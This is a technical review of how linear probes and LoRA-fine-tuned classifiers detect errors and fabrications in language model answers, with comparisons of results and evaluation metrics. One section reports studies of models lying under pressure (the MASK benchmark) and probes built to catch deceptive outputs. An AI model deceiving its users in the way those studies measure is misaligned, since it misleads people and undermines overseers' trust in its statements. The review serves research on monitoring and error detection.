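# Linear probes and fine-tuned classifiers for detecting language model errors

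## How probes and fine-tuned classifiers detect a model's errors

Some of what large language models write is wrong, and the wording rarely reveals the errors, because a model states an invented date as fluently as a real one. An error detector scores each answer so that a person or another program can check, withhold or discard the doubtful ones.

Researchers build detectors for a language model's errors in two main ways. They can leave the model unchanged and train a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes internally while it answers. Or they can fine-tune a language model to output an error score itself. Some researchers doubt that either method detects errors rather than features that tend to accompany them, such as a hard question or a long answer.

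### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from the previous layer's vectors, mixing in information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector computed for one token at one layer. Activations change with the text, while the weights, which are the numbers that govern these computations, are set in training and stay the same for every text.

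Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, worked with two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama-2-7b. Each layer of these models produces a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token. A typical probe uses just one of the 6,400 vectors, about 26 million numbers in all, that a 200-token answer produces.

Azaria and Mitchell reason that the activations of a good predictor, including this vector, should carry some information about whether the text so far is true, because what comes next depends on it. For example, a remark about old misconceptions is more likely after a sentence stating that the sun orbits the Earth than after the correct version. The model can still write falsehoods because it generates one token at a time and can't revise earlier ones. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible opening, since Pluto was once considered the smallest planet,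 but few correct sentences begin that way. In early 2023, GPT-4 continued it by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet, which is false. A detector that reads the activations at the end of the sentence may pick up evidence that came too late to prevent the mistake.

### The linear probe

A linear probe turns one activation into one probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation and w is a list of weights, one for each entry in h. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, b is a single extra number, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any total to a number between 0 and 1. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to estimate the probability that a token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. Geometrically, w defines a direction in the space of activations,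 and the probe measures how far along that direction an activation lies.

To find w and b, researchers need graded answers. They put a set of questions to the model, store each answer together with an activation (often that of the last token), and have a grader mark the answer. The mark is the correctness label: say y = 1 for an error and y = 0 for a correct answer, though many papers have it the other way round. Logistic regression then chooses the w and b that make the following quantity as small as possible over the N examples:

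−(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + α‖w‖²

A confident mistake adds a lot to the sum. If an answer is wrong, a probe that gave it p = 0.9 adds 0.11, and a probe that gave it p = 0.1 adds 2.30. The last term keeps the weights small. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which fits the same kind of probe to a different label, sets this term's strength α on separate development data. The penalty is necessary because a probe with 4,096 weights can in general separate a thousand training examples perfectly even when the labels are random, and such a probe would be useless on new answers.

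Fitting a linear probe is otherwise easy because the problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, so the search can't get stuck in a false minimum. Fitting also leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Researchers often choose the layer by trial. *LUMOS* (2026) fits a separate probe at every layer and keeps the one that does best on development questions. Its training set includes one correct and one incorrect answer to every question, so the question alone doesn't reveal the label.

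The choice of grader matters because a detector also learns from the labels the grader gets wrong. A string comparison is enough for multiple-choice questions. For computer programs, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) takes its labels from unit tests, small automatic checks that the code either passes or fails. Free-text answers are harder to grade. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) compared three automatic graders with human ones on five school and university subjects. Accuracy estimates were off by an average of 16.8 percentage points when the grader searched the answer for the reference string, 8.7 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo as grader, and 4.5 points with GPT-4. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo because of cost.

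### Training the model's own weights

A fine-tuned classifier is a model with some or all of its own weights trained further so that it outputs the label. The most thorough version trains all the weights. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a new output head, which produces a single number, and trained the head and the entire model together to predict whether the model could answer a given question. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training set included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know".

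Such a head does much the same job as a probe, but a probe can only use information already in the model's activations. Fine-tuning also adjusts the layers below the head, so the activation that reaches it carries more of the information useful for classification.

Training every weight of a large model is expensive, and it leaves a second full-sized model to store. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed the usual way round this, low-rank adaptation. A layer contains large matrices of weights. LoRA keeps such a matrix W fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with

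W + BA

in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and only, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. The number 8 is the rank. Training changes A and B only, and B starts at zero, so the first step begins from the original model. Afterwards an operator can add BA into W, which costs no extra time when the model runs, or subtract it again. For GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file that each new task requires from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

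Error detectors use LoRA in several ways. The LoRA probe of Obeso and colleagues is a linear readout trained jointly with LoRA matrices in all the layers below it. Kapoor and colleagues tested a similar design and one without a readout. In the second design, they append a question asking whether the proposed answer is correct, with the options "i" for no and "ii" for yes, and train the model to put its probability on the right option. *HARISSA* (2026) trains LoRA on graded answers with temporary heads, discards the heads, and fits logistic-regression probes to the adapted model's activations. The word "probe" therefore doesn't always mean that the model is frozen, or that the detector is linear. The "Probe" in Kapoor and colleagues, for example, is a small neural network that reads a frozen model's activations, as is the classifier of Azaria and Mitchell.

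Another option is to fine-tune a separate model as a judge. The judge reads the question and answer as text and has no access to the activations of the model that wrote the answer. It is often smaller than that model, which can make results hard to interpret. Comparing a probe with LoRA on the same model shows what changing the weights adds, because both detectors start from the same knowledge. But when researchers compare a probe on a large model with a small fine-tuned judge, the models also differ in size and knowledge, so the probe may win only because the large model has more knowledge.

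The methods also differ in how they affect the model that answers. A probe on frozen activations leaves the answers unchanged and adds almost no computation. A separate judge also leaves them unchanged but requires a second model to read the text. Full fine-tuning overwrites the original model, so an operator who wants the old answers must keep a copy. With LoRA, the effect depends on when the added matrices are switched on. If the operator switches them off for answering and on for judging, the answers stay the same but the text has to go through the model twice; Kapoor and colleagues list the need for two sets of weights as a drawback of their method. If the matrices stay on throughout, the model produces the score as it writes, but its answers may change. Obeso and colleagues limit this change by penalising any departure from the original model's word probabilities. At a middling penalty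 strength, the divergence was close to zero (0.0046) and the model kept its score on a general knowledge test, though even this small change may be too much for some uses.

### Counting the trained parameters

The methods differ greatly in how many parameters they train. Llama-2-7b, for example, has 32 layers, and its activations have 4,096 numbers each. A linear probe on one of these activations has 4,097 parameters, one weight for each number plus the constant b.

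*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of LoRA parameters per matrix as the rank times the sum of the matrix's input and output dimensions. At rank 8, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 LoRA parameters, compared with 16,777,216 in the matrix itself. Hu and colleagues mostly adapted two matrices per layer. Over 32 layers, that is 64 matrices and 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 parameters, about a thousand times as many as the probe has but only about 0.06% of a model with seven billion weights.

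Non-linear probes fall between linear probes and LoRA in parameter count. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier passes the activation through three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. It has about 1.09 million parameters, which is much closer to LoRA than to a linear probe.

### Four things a detector may be after

Papers on error detection use terms such as truthfulness, hallucination, honesty and correctness loosely, but a detector for one may not work for another. The table sorts four possible replies from a model asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

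| Reply | Correct answer? | True statement? | Fabrication? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital is Sydney", from a model that names Sydney whenever anyone asks | No | No | No | No |
| "The capital is Sydney", in an advertisement for a Sydney hotel, from a model that otherwise names Canberra | No | No | No | Yes |
| "The capital is Canberra, on a site chosen by the surveyor Edmund Harlow", a man the model has made up | Yes | No | Yes | No |
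| "The capital lies in the southern hemisphere" | No | Yes | No | No |

An answer is correct or incorrect relative to a question and a reference answer, while a statement can be true or false regardless of who wrote it or whether it answers anything. Azaria and Mitchell mostly tested truth in this sense, by feeding the model sentences from a prepared list. Although their title includes the word "lying", they labeled each sentence only as true or false.

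Fabrication is narrower than falsehood. *HAD* (2025) separates statements that contradict established knowledge from fabrications, which present unverifiable material with no basis in the real world, such as invented people, concepts and objects. Sydney is a real city, so naming it as Australia's capital is a contradiction, not a fabrication. In practice, the two are hard to keep separate. Obeso and colleagues aim to detect fabricated entities, and they acknowledge that many errors are wrong relations between real things. But for the trivia questions in their training data they label the answer itself, so a real but wrong name can count as a hallucinated entity, and their detector learns a mixture of fabrication and incorrectness.

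Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver take it as true. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a similar definition from psychology. Under either definition, a correct answer can be a lie if the model believes something else. Ren and colleagues first put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement. They then establish its belief by asking about the same matter neutrally several times and requiring consistent replies. They count a statement made under pressure as a lie if it differs from that belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to hold more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). Ren and colleagues complain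 that developers often report tests of accuracy as tests of honesty.

Some probes are trained to detect deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from non-deceptive ones. The probes reached over 90% accuracy on some models but did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters. These results can't be compared with accuracy at detecting honest mistakes, where the model has no true belief to hide.

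### Measuring a detector

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers call AUC. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random error above a random correct answer. For example, a detector might give two wrong answers error scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three scores for right answers, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. The detector therefore orders five of the six possible pairs of wrong and right answers correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

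An AUROC of 0.5, the score of random guessing, is often too low a baseline for judging a probe. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, a probe that reads the hidden state at the last token of the task, before the model has written any code, predicts success with an AUROC of 0.881. A predictor that uses only the length of the task description gets 0.657.

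AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a working system has to use one. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of errors caught when the threshold wrongly flags a set share of correct answers. In the example, a threshold that flags no correct answers must be above 0.6, and it catches one of the two errors, a recall of 50%. If the operator accepts one false alarm among the three correct answers, a lower threshold catches both errors.

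The two measures can rank detectors differently. On a set of mathematics problems, Obeso and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.875 for their LoRA probe on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.864 for the linear probe. But at a false positive rate of 10%, the LoRA probe caught 65% of the errors and the linear probe caught 69%.

The share of flagged answers that are actually wrong depends on how common errors are, as well as on the detector's recall and false positive rate. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a detector with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate flags 35 wrong answers and 95 correct ones.

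Calibration is a separate property. A detector is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives an 80% chance of being correct, about 80% are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its actual accuracy, weighted by bin size. Subtracting the five error scores above from 1 turns them into confidences. The two answers below 0.5 have an average confidence of 0.25, and half of them are right, so the gap is 0.25. The three above 0.5 average 0.73, and two of them are right, so the gap is 0.07. The weighted average is 0.14. Binning conventions vary. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin, while Kapoor and colleagues space the bins evenly, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

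A detector can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated, since halving every score would not change its AUROC. Kapoor and colleagues report an extreme case in which LLaMA-2 7B got only 3.2% of its answers right. Their LoRA detector had an AUROC of 0.80 on those answers but a calibration error of 46%, and on average it gave them roughly a 50% chance of being correct.

### Where the methods came from

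Linear probes were first used to study image classifiers. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to successive layers of networks such as ResNet-50 and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth. They compared probes to thermometers, which measure a system without influencing it. They noted that one could fit a probe to any label, but they did not aim to find errors.

Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, studied two ways to estimate whether a language model's answers are correct. For P(True), which requires no training, the researchers show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and measure the probability it assigns to "true". P(IK), short for "I know", comes from the fine-tuned head and is based on the question alone. Their largest model, with 52 billion weights, reached an AUROC of 0.864 for P(IK) on trivia questions of the kind it had trained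 on.

A year later, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's activations without changing the model's weights. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements, and always tested the classifier on a topic it had not seen. At the best layer for each model, average accuracy was 71% with OPT-6.7b and 83% with Llama-2-7b, compared with 50% for guessing. The same classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, had 54% accuracy, as did asking OPT-6.7b directly with a few worked examples.

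Accuracy fell when the classifier was tested on 245 statements that OPT-6.7b had written itself. The best layer reached 64%, because the classifier labeled most of the plausible statements as true. Using part of the new data to choose a stricter threshold raised this to 71%. GPT-4, which saw only the text, agreed with the human judges on 84% of the statements. But GPT-4 is far more capable than OPT-6.7b, so the comparison does little to show whether activations or text are better evidence.

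## The case for fine-tuning the model's layers

A language model learns by predicting the next token, so an activation holds what the layers below it have computed for that purpose. Azaria and Mitchell inferred that activations should carry some information about truth, because truth affects what comes next. The case for fine-tuning starts with how weak that effect can be. After "The capital of Australia is Sydney", the most likely next token is a full stop, and it would be just as likely after "Canberra". Next-token training therefore puts little pressure on the layers to compute, by the end of the answer, whether it is wrong.

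A linear probe on that activation can fail for several reasons. The model may never have compared the answer with the facts stored in its weights, or it may have done so at another token or layer. The activation may also contain the result in a form that no single direction captures. Suppose one feature stands for "the question asks for a city" and another for "the answer is a city", and the answer is wrong when exactly one of them is present. No weighted sum of the two features can pick out those cases.

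Fine-tuning can in principle fix all of these problems. During training, the error signal passes back from the output head through the layers beneath it and adjusts their trainable weights, so that the layers make the comparison and put the result where the head reads it. Training doesn't have to supply the facts, and it couldn't supply many, because 20,000 labels of "right" or "wrong" contain at most 20,000 bits (2.5 kilobytes) of information. A fine-tuned detector that works on unfamiliar questions must therefore rely mostly on what the model learned earlier, or on general patterns in the model's errors.

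If this view is correct, fine-tuning the model's layers should detect errors better than training a probe on the frozen layers, given the same model, labels and test questions.

### The first direct comparison

Kapoor and colleagues ran the first direct test. They used LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. Their training data were about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 public datasets, on subjects such as school science, common sense and mathematics. For each model, they trained three detectors and compared them with simpler methods, including one that asks the model, without extra training, whether its answer is correct.

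| Detector | Model's weights | Asks the model if the answer is correct? | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained question | Frozen | Yes | Model's probability for the option meaning "correct" |
| Probe | Frozen | No | Small trained neural network |
| LoRA | Adapted | No | Small trained neural network |
| LoRA with question | Adapted | Yes | Model's probability for the option meaning "correct" |

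The test questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. Kapoor and colleagues used them both as multiple choice and as open-ended questions, with the options removed so that the model had to write its own answer.

The frozen probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions but fell short on open-ended ones, where good results required both fine-tuning the model's layers and putting the question in words. The paper gives the individual methods' scores only in charts, but a separate table lists the fine-tuned detector's averages over the six models as an AUROC of 0.716 and a calibration error of 10.8%.

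The probe does well on multiple-choice questions but not on open-ended ones, which is consistent with the case for fine-tuning. In multiple choice, the answer is a single letter, and the probability the model assigns to that letter already predicts fairly well whether it is right. In an open-ended answer, the probability is divided among many phrasings of the same idea, and Kapoor and colleagues found that it predicted correctness poorly. The frozen model has therefore computed something close to the correctness label for multiple choice but not for open-ended answers.

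*Calibration-Tuning* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, reports a similar comparison on multiple-choice MMLU, using LLaMA-2 7B after some general training in following instructions. A linear classifier on the frozen last layer had a calibration error of 20.3%. When the same model was asked whether its answer was correct, the error was 15.3% with no further training and 12.1% after fine-tuning on that question.

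These calibration errors are weak evidence about what the layers compute, because simply rescaling the scores can lower them. In the same experiments, Kapoor and colleagues reduced the error to 12.5% by fitting a single scaling number to the model's answer probabilities, using MMLU's own training questions. The share of correct yes-or-no verdicts is more informative, and it rose from 53.0% before fine-tuning to 64.0% after. The model answered 49.3% of the questions correctly, so a detector that called every answer wrong would have scored 50.7%, which is barely below the score before fine-tuning but clearly below the score after it.

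The main study has two weaknesses as a test of frozen against trained layers. Its probe reads only the last layer, which is used to choose the next word, and an earlier layer might have worked better. The table above also has no row for a frozen model that is asked whether the answer is correct, with a trained probe reading its activations after the question. The question alone might make a frozen model do the comparison, so some of the advantage of "LoRA with question" over the probe may come from the question rather than the adapted weights. The workshop results suggest this, since asking the untrained model gave better calibration than a trained classifier that read the activations without asking.

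The probe's shortfall is hard to attribute to linearity, however, because the probe is a small neural network and can combine features in ways that a linear probe can't. Kapoor and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned detector needed only about a thousand labels to beat the simpler methods and was more robust than the probe to changes in question format. They found that it could be used to assess other models' answers, but that it lost much of its advantage when they trained it on deliberately wrong answers.

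### Labels for single names and dates

A single label per answer is of limited use for a page of text that mixes true and invented details. Obeso and colleagues compared linear and LoRA probes on long text, with a separate label for each entity, such as a name, date or citation. Their comparison is also better controlled than Kapoor and colleagues', because both probes have the same readout, read the same layer and train on the same labels with the same main loss.

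To build the training set, Obeso and colleagues asked models for biographies, legal histories, summaries of research with references and other texts full of facts, with as many specific details as possible. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each answer, looked for evidence and labeled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated. The labeling cost about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers in the training set.

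The labels are noisy. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a second check, Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in passages rewritten from Wikipedia. The labeling procedure found 729 of them (80.6%) but also flagged 15.8% of the entities they had left unchanged. Since real but obscure entities are hard to confirm on the web, a detector could score well by learning to flag obscure entities, and LoRA, with far more trainable parameters, might learn this better than a linear probe.

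One result suggests that the detectors did not merely learn the labeler's mistakes. When Obeso and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, relabel 224 test answers, the detectors' AUROC rose slightly, from 0.910 to 0.923 for the 8-billion-weight Llama and from 0.933 to 0.941 for the 70-billion-weight one. If the detectors had learned errors peculiar to Sonnet, the original labeler, their scores should have fallen. But both labelers used web search and followed the same rules, so they could share a bias against obscure entities.

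The loss function deals with another problem, which is that a labeled phrase is usually longer than the mistake in it. If "born in 2002" is wrong, the error may lie entirely in the last token, "02". Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two terms:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ · BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ within s)

Here pᵢ is the detector's score for token i, and BCE is the logistic-regression loss for a single item. The first sum runs over all tokens. Tokens inside an entity have a weight wᵢ of 10 and the rest have a weight of 1, because otherwise the many ordinary words would outweigh the entities. The second sum runs over the entities s and counts only the highest-scoring token in each.

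Suppose the tokens of "born in 2002" get scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Before weighting, the first term is 7.01 (2.30 for each of the three low scores and 0.11 for the high one), even though the detector has found the mistake. The second term is only 0.11. For a genuine entity, the second term is small only if every token scores low. Training starts with ω at 0, so that the detector learns from every token through the first term, and then raises ω to 1, so that the detector can focus on the tokens that matter.

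The table shows results for the two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, on four test sets: LongFact (long factual answers), HealthBench (long medical answers), TriviaQA (short trivia answers) and MATH (worked mathematics problems). The training data did not include HealthBench or MATH. Recall is given at a 10% false positive rate. For comparison, the third column gives the best of three scores that don't require labels. Two of these come from the model's word probabilities, and the other measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning.

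| Test set | Model | Best score without labels (AUROC) | Linear probe (AUROC) | LoRA probe (AUROC) | Linear probe (recall) | LoRA probe (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.588 | 0.680 |
| LongFact | 70B | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.645 | 0.723 |
| HealthBench | 8B | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.584 | 0.680 |
| HealthBench | 70B | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.648 | 0.712 |
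| TriviaQA | 8B | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.765 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA | 70B | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.859 | 0.949 |
| MATH | 8B | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.574 | 0.691 |
| MATH | 70B | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 | 0.688 | 0.648 |

The LoRA probe has a higher AUROC than the linear probe in all eight rows. With the 8B model, the LoRA probe beats the best label-free score on both TriviaQA and MATH, but the linear probe doesn't on either. The trivia scores are inflated for every method, though, because Obeso and colleagues removed the doubtful cases by keeping only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times.

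If the 70B model writes 1,000 entities and fabricates 100 of them, a false positive rate of 10% means that both detectors wrongly flag 90 of the 900 genuine ones. The linear probe catches about 65 of the fabrications and the LoRA probe about 72, so 42% of the linear probe's flags are correct, compared with 44% of the LoRA probe's. Training the layers reduces the number of missed fabrications by a fifth, from 35 to 28, which is useful but still leaves more than a quarter of all fabrications undetected.

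The gain also appears in other models. Obeso and colleagues repeated the LongFact test with three more models, training each pair of detectors on just 2,000 long answers. AUROC rose from 0.820 to 0.873 for Gemma-2-9B, from 0.838 to 0.895 for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 0.848 to 0.889 for Mistral-Small-24B, and recall rose by 8 to 12 percentage points.

The one exception in the main table is the linear probe's higher recall on MATH with the 70B model. The test has 500 problems, and only those the model gets wrong count toward recall. If the model gets a quarter of the problems wrong, the probe's lead is about five answers. That is too few to show that linear probes are better at mathematics, especially since LoRA leads by a wider margin with the 8B model. But the AUROC gap on MATH with the 70B model is also the smallest in the table, so the benefit of LoRA may not hold on data very different from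 the training data.

The choice of layer may also explain some of the gap of about 0.04. Both detectors read a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and Obeso and colleagues did not search for the linear probe's best layer in this comparison. LoRA can adapt the earlier layers to put useful information there, whereas a linear probe can only use the information already there.

### Where the gain comes from

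Two changes simpler than LoRA help show where its gain over a linear probe comes from. A researcher can replace the linear readout with a small neural network, which extracts more complicated patterns from the same activations, or keep the linear readout and add something to the model's input that changes the activations.

The evidence for neural-network readouts is mixed. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, compared linear and neural-network readouts on a frozen Qwen2.5-7B, using entity labels from Obeso and colleagues. They report that the network raised AUROC from 0.902 to 0.953 on LongFact and from 0.834 to 0.922 on TriviaQA, but lowered it from 0.965 to 0.955 on HealthBench. However, AUROC and accuracy are identical to four decimal places in every row of their results. Two such different measures would almost never match that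 closely, so at least one of the columns is probably wrong.

Their figures for recall at a 10% false positive rate don't have this problem, and the gains are much smaller except on TriviaQA. Recall rose from 0.689 to 0.702 on LongFact and from 0.735 to 0.770 on HealthBench. On TriviaQA it rose from 0.173 to 0.689, but the starting point is suspiciously low, because Obeso and colleagues' linear probe reached 0.765 on trivia with a model of similar size. Liang and Wang also introduced a new loss function, which may account for some of the improvement. Removing one of its terms lowered AUROC by 0.37, far more than any difference between the two readouts.

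*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared linear and neural-network probes at every layer of three models, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, on four datasets. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the two kinds of probe had nearly the same AUROC across layers. If frozen activations held much information about errors that a linear probe can't use, the neural network should have scored higher somewhere. Together with the shortfall of Kapoor and colleagues' neural-network probe on open-ended questions, this suggests that a better readout recovers little, and that the gain from LoRA comes from changing the activations.

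Training can also change the activations while the weights stay fixed. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input, usually at the beginning. These vectors occupy positions in the sequence as tokens do, but training can give them any values, including ones that match no word. Since each layer mixes in information from earlier positions, vectors at the start can influence the activations of every token after them. They work like a written instruction to check the answer, but are learned through training.

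Training adjusts the added vectors and a linear readout together. With M vectors of d numbers each, there are M × d + d + 1 trainable parameters. For Qwen3-8B, where d is 4,096, using five vectors gives 24,577 trainable parameters. That is six times as many as a linear probe has, but less than 1% of the roughly four million in a typical LoRA setup for a model of this size.

Mrykhin and Malykh tested the method on three sizes of Qwen3 and three datasets: TriviaQA, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K and the medical exam questions of MedQA. They used validation data to choose the layer the linear probe read, so a badly placed readout didn't lower its scores. The added vectors still reliably improved AUROC over the probe in 8 of the 9 combinations, by between 0.027 and 0.113. The exception was the smallest model on MedQA, where both detectors were close to guessing (0.514 and 0.519).

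The gain grew with model size on every dataset. On TriviaQA it was 0.027 for the model with 0.6 billion weights, 0.094 for the one with 8 billion and 0.113 for the one with 32 billion. This is consistent with the case for fine-tuning if larger models have more knowledge relevant to judging an answer but don't apply it unprompted.

The linear probe may also have done worse because the penalty on its weights was fixed, while larger models have longer activation vectors and so give it more weights to fit. On GSM8K, the probe for the 32-billion model had to fit 5,120 weights to 6,473 examples, which makes it easy to memorise them. Its AUROC there was 0.704, compared with 0.821 for the smallest model. The errors of a stronger model may be harder to spot, but a better-chosen penalty might have closed part of the gap. Mrykhin and Malykh also tuned the number and position of the added vectors, and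 the linear probe has no such settings.

The gain doesn't necessarily come from checking the answer. In 8 of 9 combinations, the detector with added vectors did better before the model had written its answer than the linear probe did afterwards. At that point, the detector's predictions could only be based on the question and the model's chance of answering it correctly. Both methods did poorly when Mrykhin and Malykh tested them on a different kind of data from the training data.

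Adapting the weights doesn't guarantee a good detector. Obeso and colleagues also used LoRA to train models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a sentence from a long answer contained a hallucination. The models' AUROC on this task was 0.58 to 0.68 before training and improved only slightly afterward, even though the training data included 10,000 examples. LoRA probes did much better on the same sentences.

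Kapoor and colleagues had found the reverse, that posing the question in words helped. Their answers were short and each received one verdict, while a sentence from a long text may contain several facts. A LoRA probe also learns from a label on every token, but a model trained to output "Yes" or "No" gets one label per sentence and has to gather the evidence from earlier tokens itself. These differences could explain the conflicting results, though neither group tested this. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts or training examples might have helped.

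Both groups used LoRA instead of training all the weights. A comparison on another task suggests that full fine-tuning would not have done better. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), LoRA reached an accuracy of 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07% at classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, averaged over 15 runs each. The results were this close only after the learning rate (the size of the training steps) was chosen well for each method. A poor choice had lowered LoRA's accuracy by almost two percentage points. The model was an encoder, which reads text but doesn't write it, so the result may not apply to error detection in a model that does both.

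### The effect on the model's answers

LoRA can change what the model writes if its matrices stay active while the model generates text. This is because the adapted layers are also used to predict the next word, and the detector's loss has no term that preserves the original predictions.

Obeso and colleagues therefore add a penalty and minimise

(1 − λ) · L + λ · R

where L is the detector's loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty R. In their default version, R is the ordinary next-token loss, which rewards the model for continuing to predict text well. In the version they recommend, R is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the adapted and the original model's probabilities for the next token:

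KL = Σᵥ q(v) · log [q(v) / p(v)]

Here q(v) is the adapted model's probability for token v, and p(v) is the original model's. The divergence is zero when the two agree on every token. The next-token loss depends only on the probability of the token that comes next, while KL compares the probabilities of all tokens.

The table shows the trade-off for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 rated the adapted model's reply above the original model's, so 50% means no change in quality.

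| Detector | AUROC on LongFact | KL divergence per token | Win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.854 | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.894 | 0.1048 | 35.9% | 63.4% |
| LoRA, default penalty (λ = 0.01) | 0.894 | 0.0502 | 34.4% | 67.4% |
| LoRA, KL penalty (λ = 0.5) | 0.890 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% |

Without a penalty, the model's replies became clearly worse and it lost more than seven points on MMLU. The default penalty, which Obeso and colleagues used for their main results, did little to improve the replies. The KL penalty at λ = 0.5 kept 90% of LoRA's gain in AUROC over the linear probe, with no measurable loss of quality.

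If the original model is evenly split between two words, a KL divergence of 0.1048 corresponds to a shift to about 72% and 28%, and a divergence of 0.0046 to a shift to about 55% and 45%. Because these figures are averages per token, 0.0046 adds up to about 2.3 over a 500-token answer, which is enough for the adapted model to write a noticeably different answer of similar quality. An operator who needs exactly the original answers can't get them from the adapted model.

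Fine-tuning can change more than a model's wording. Obeso and colleagues report anecdotally that, with weak penalties and the readout on the last layer, adapted models sometimes became more cautious. One named the wrong referee for a match, as the original model had, but added that it couldn't confirm this. Admitting doubt may be an improvement, but the model's errors are then no longer the ones the detector learned to find.

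Obeso and colleagues also ran the KL-penalised detector while the model was writing answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. They stopped the model and had it decline to answer as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. Without the detector, Llama-3.3-70B attempted 76.1% of the questions and got 27.9% of those right. With a threshold of 0.5, it attempted 19.1% and got 50.4% of those right. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9, and right answers from about 21 to 10. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss of right answers too large for practical use.

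The other solution is to run the adapted model only on finished answers, in a separate pass, so the detector needs no penalty to protect them. Kapoor and colleagues do this. In their workshop paper, when the fine-tuned model also wrote the answers, accuracy fell from 49.3% to 47.0% and calibration error rose from 12.1% to 13.6%. They still penalize changes to the model's word probabilities, because doing so improves the detector itself. In their main study, the penalty cut average calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8% and raised AUROC slightly, from 0.702 to 0.716.

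For their main results, Obeso and colleagues also ran each detector as, in effect, a separate pass, testing it on text that the unmodified model had written. The AUROC of 0.905 for the 70B model is therefore what an operator could expect from checking finished answers. It doesn't show how well the detector would do on text written with the LoRA matrices switched on.

A separate pass takes less time than writing the answer did, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but has to write them one by one. It still requires about as much computation as writing the answer, because the adapted model can't reuse the intermediate results that the original stored while writing, which come from unadapted layers. To stop an answer midway, the operator would have to run the adapted model alongside the original from the first token.

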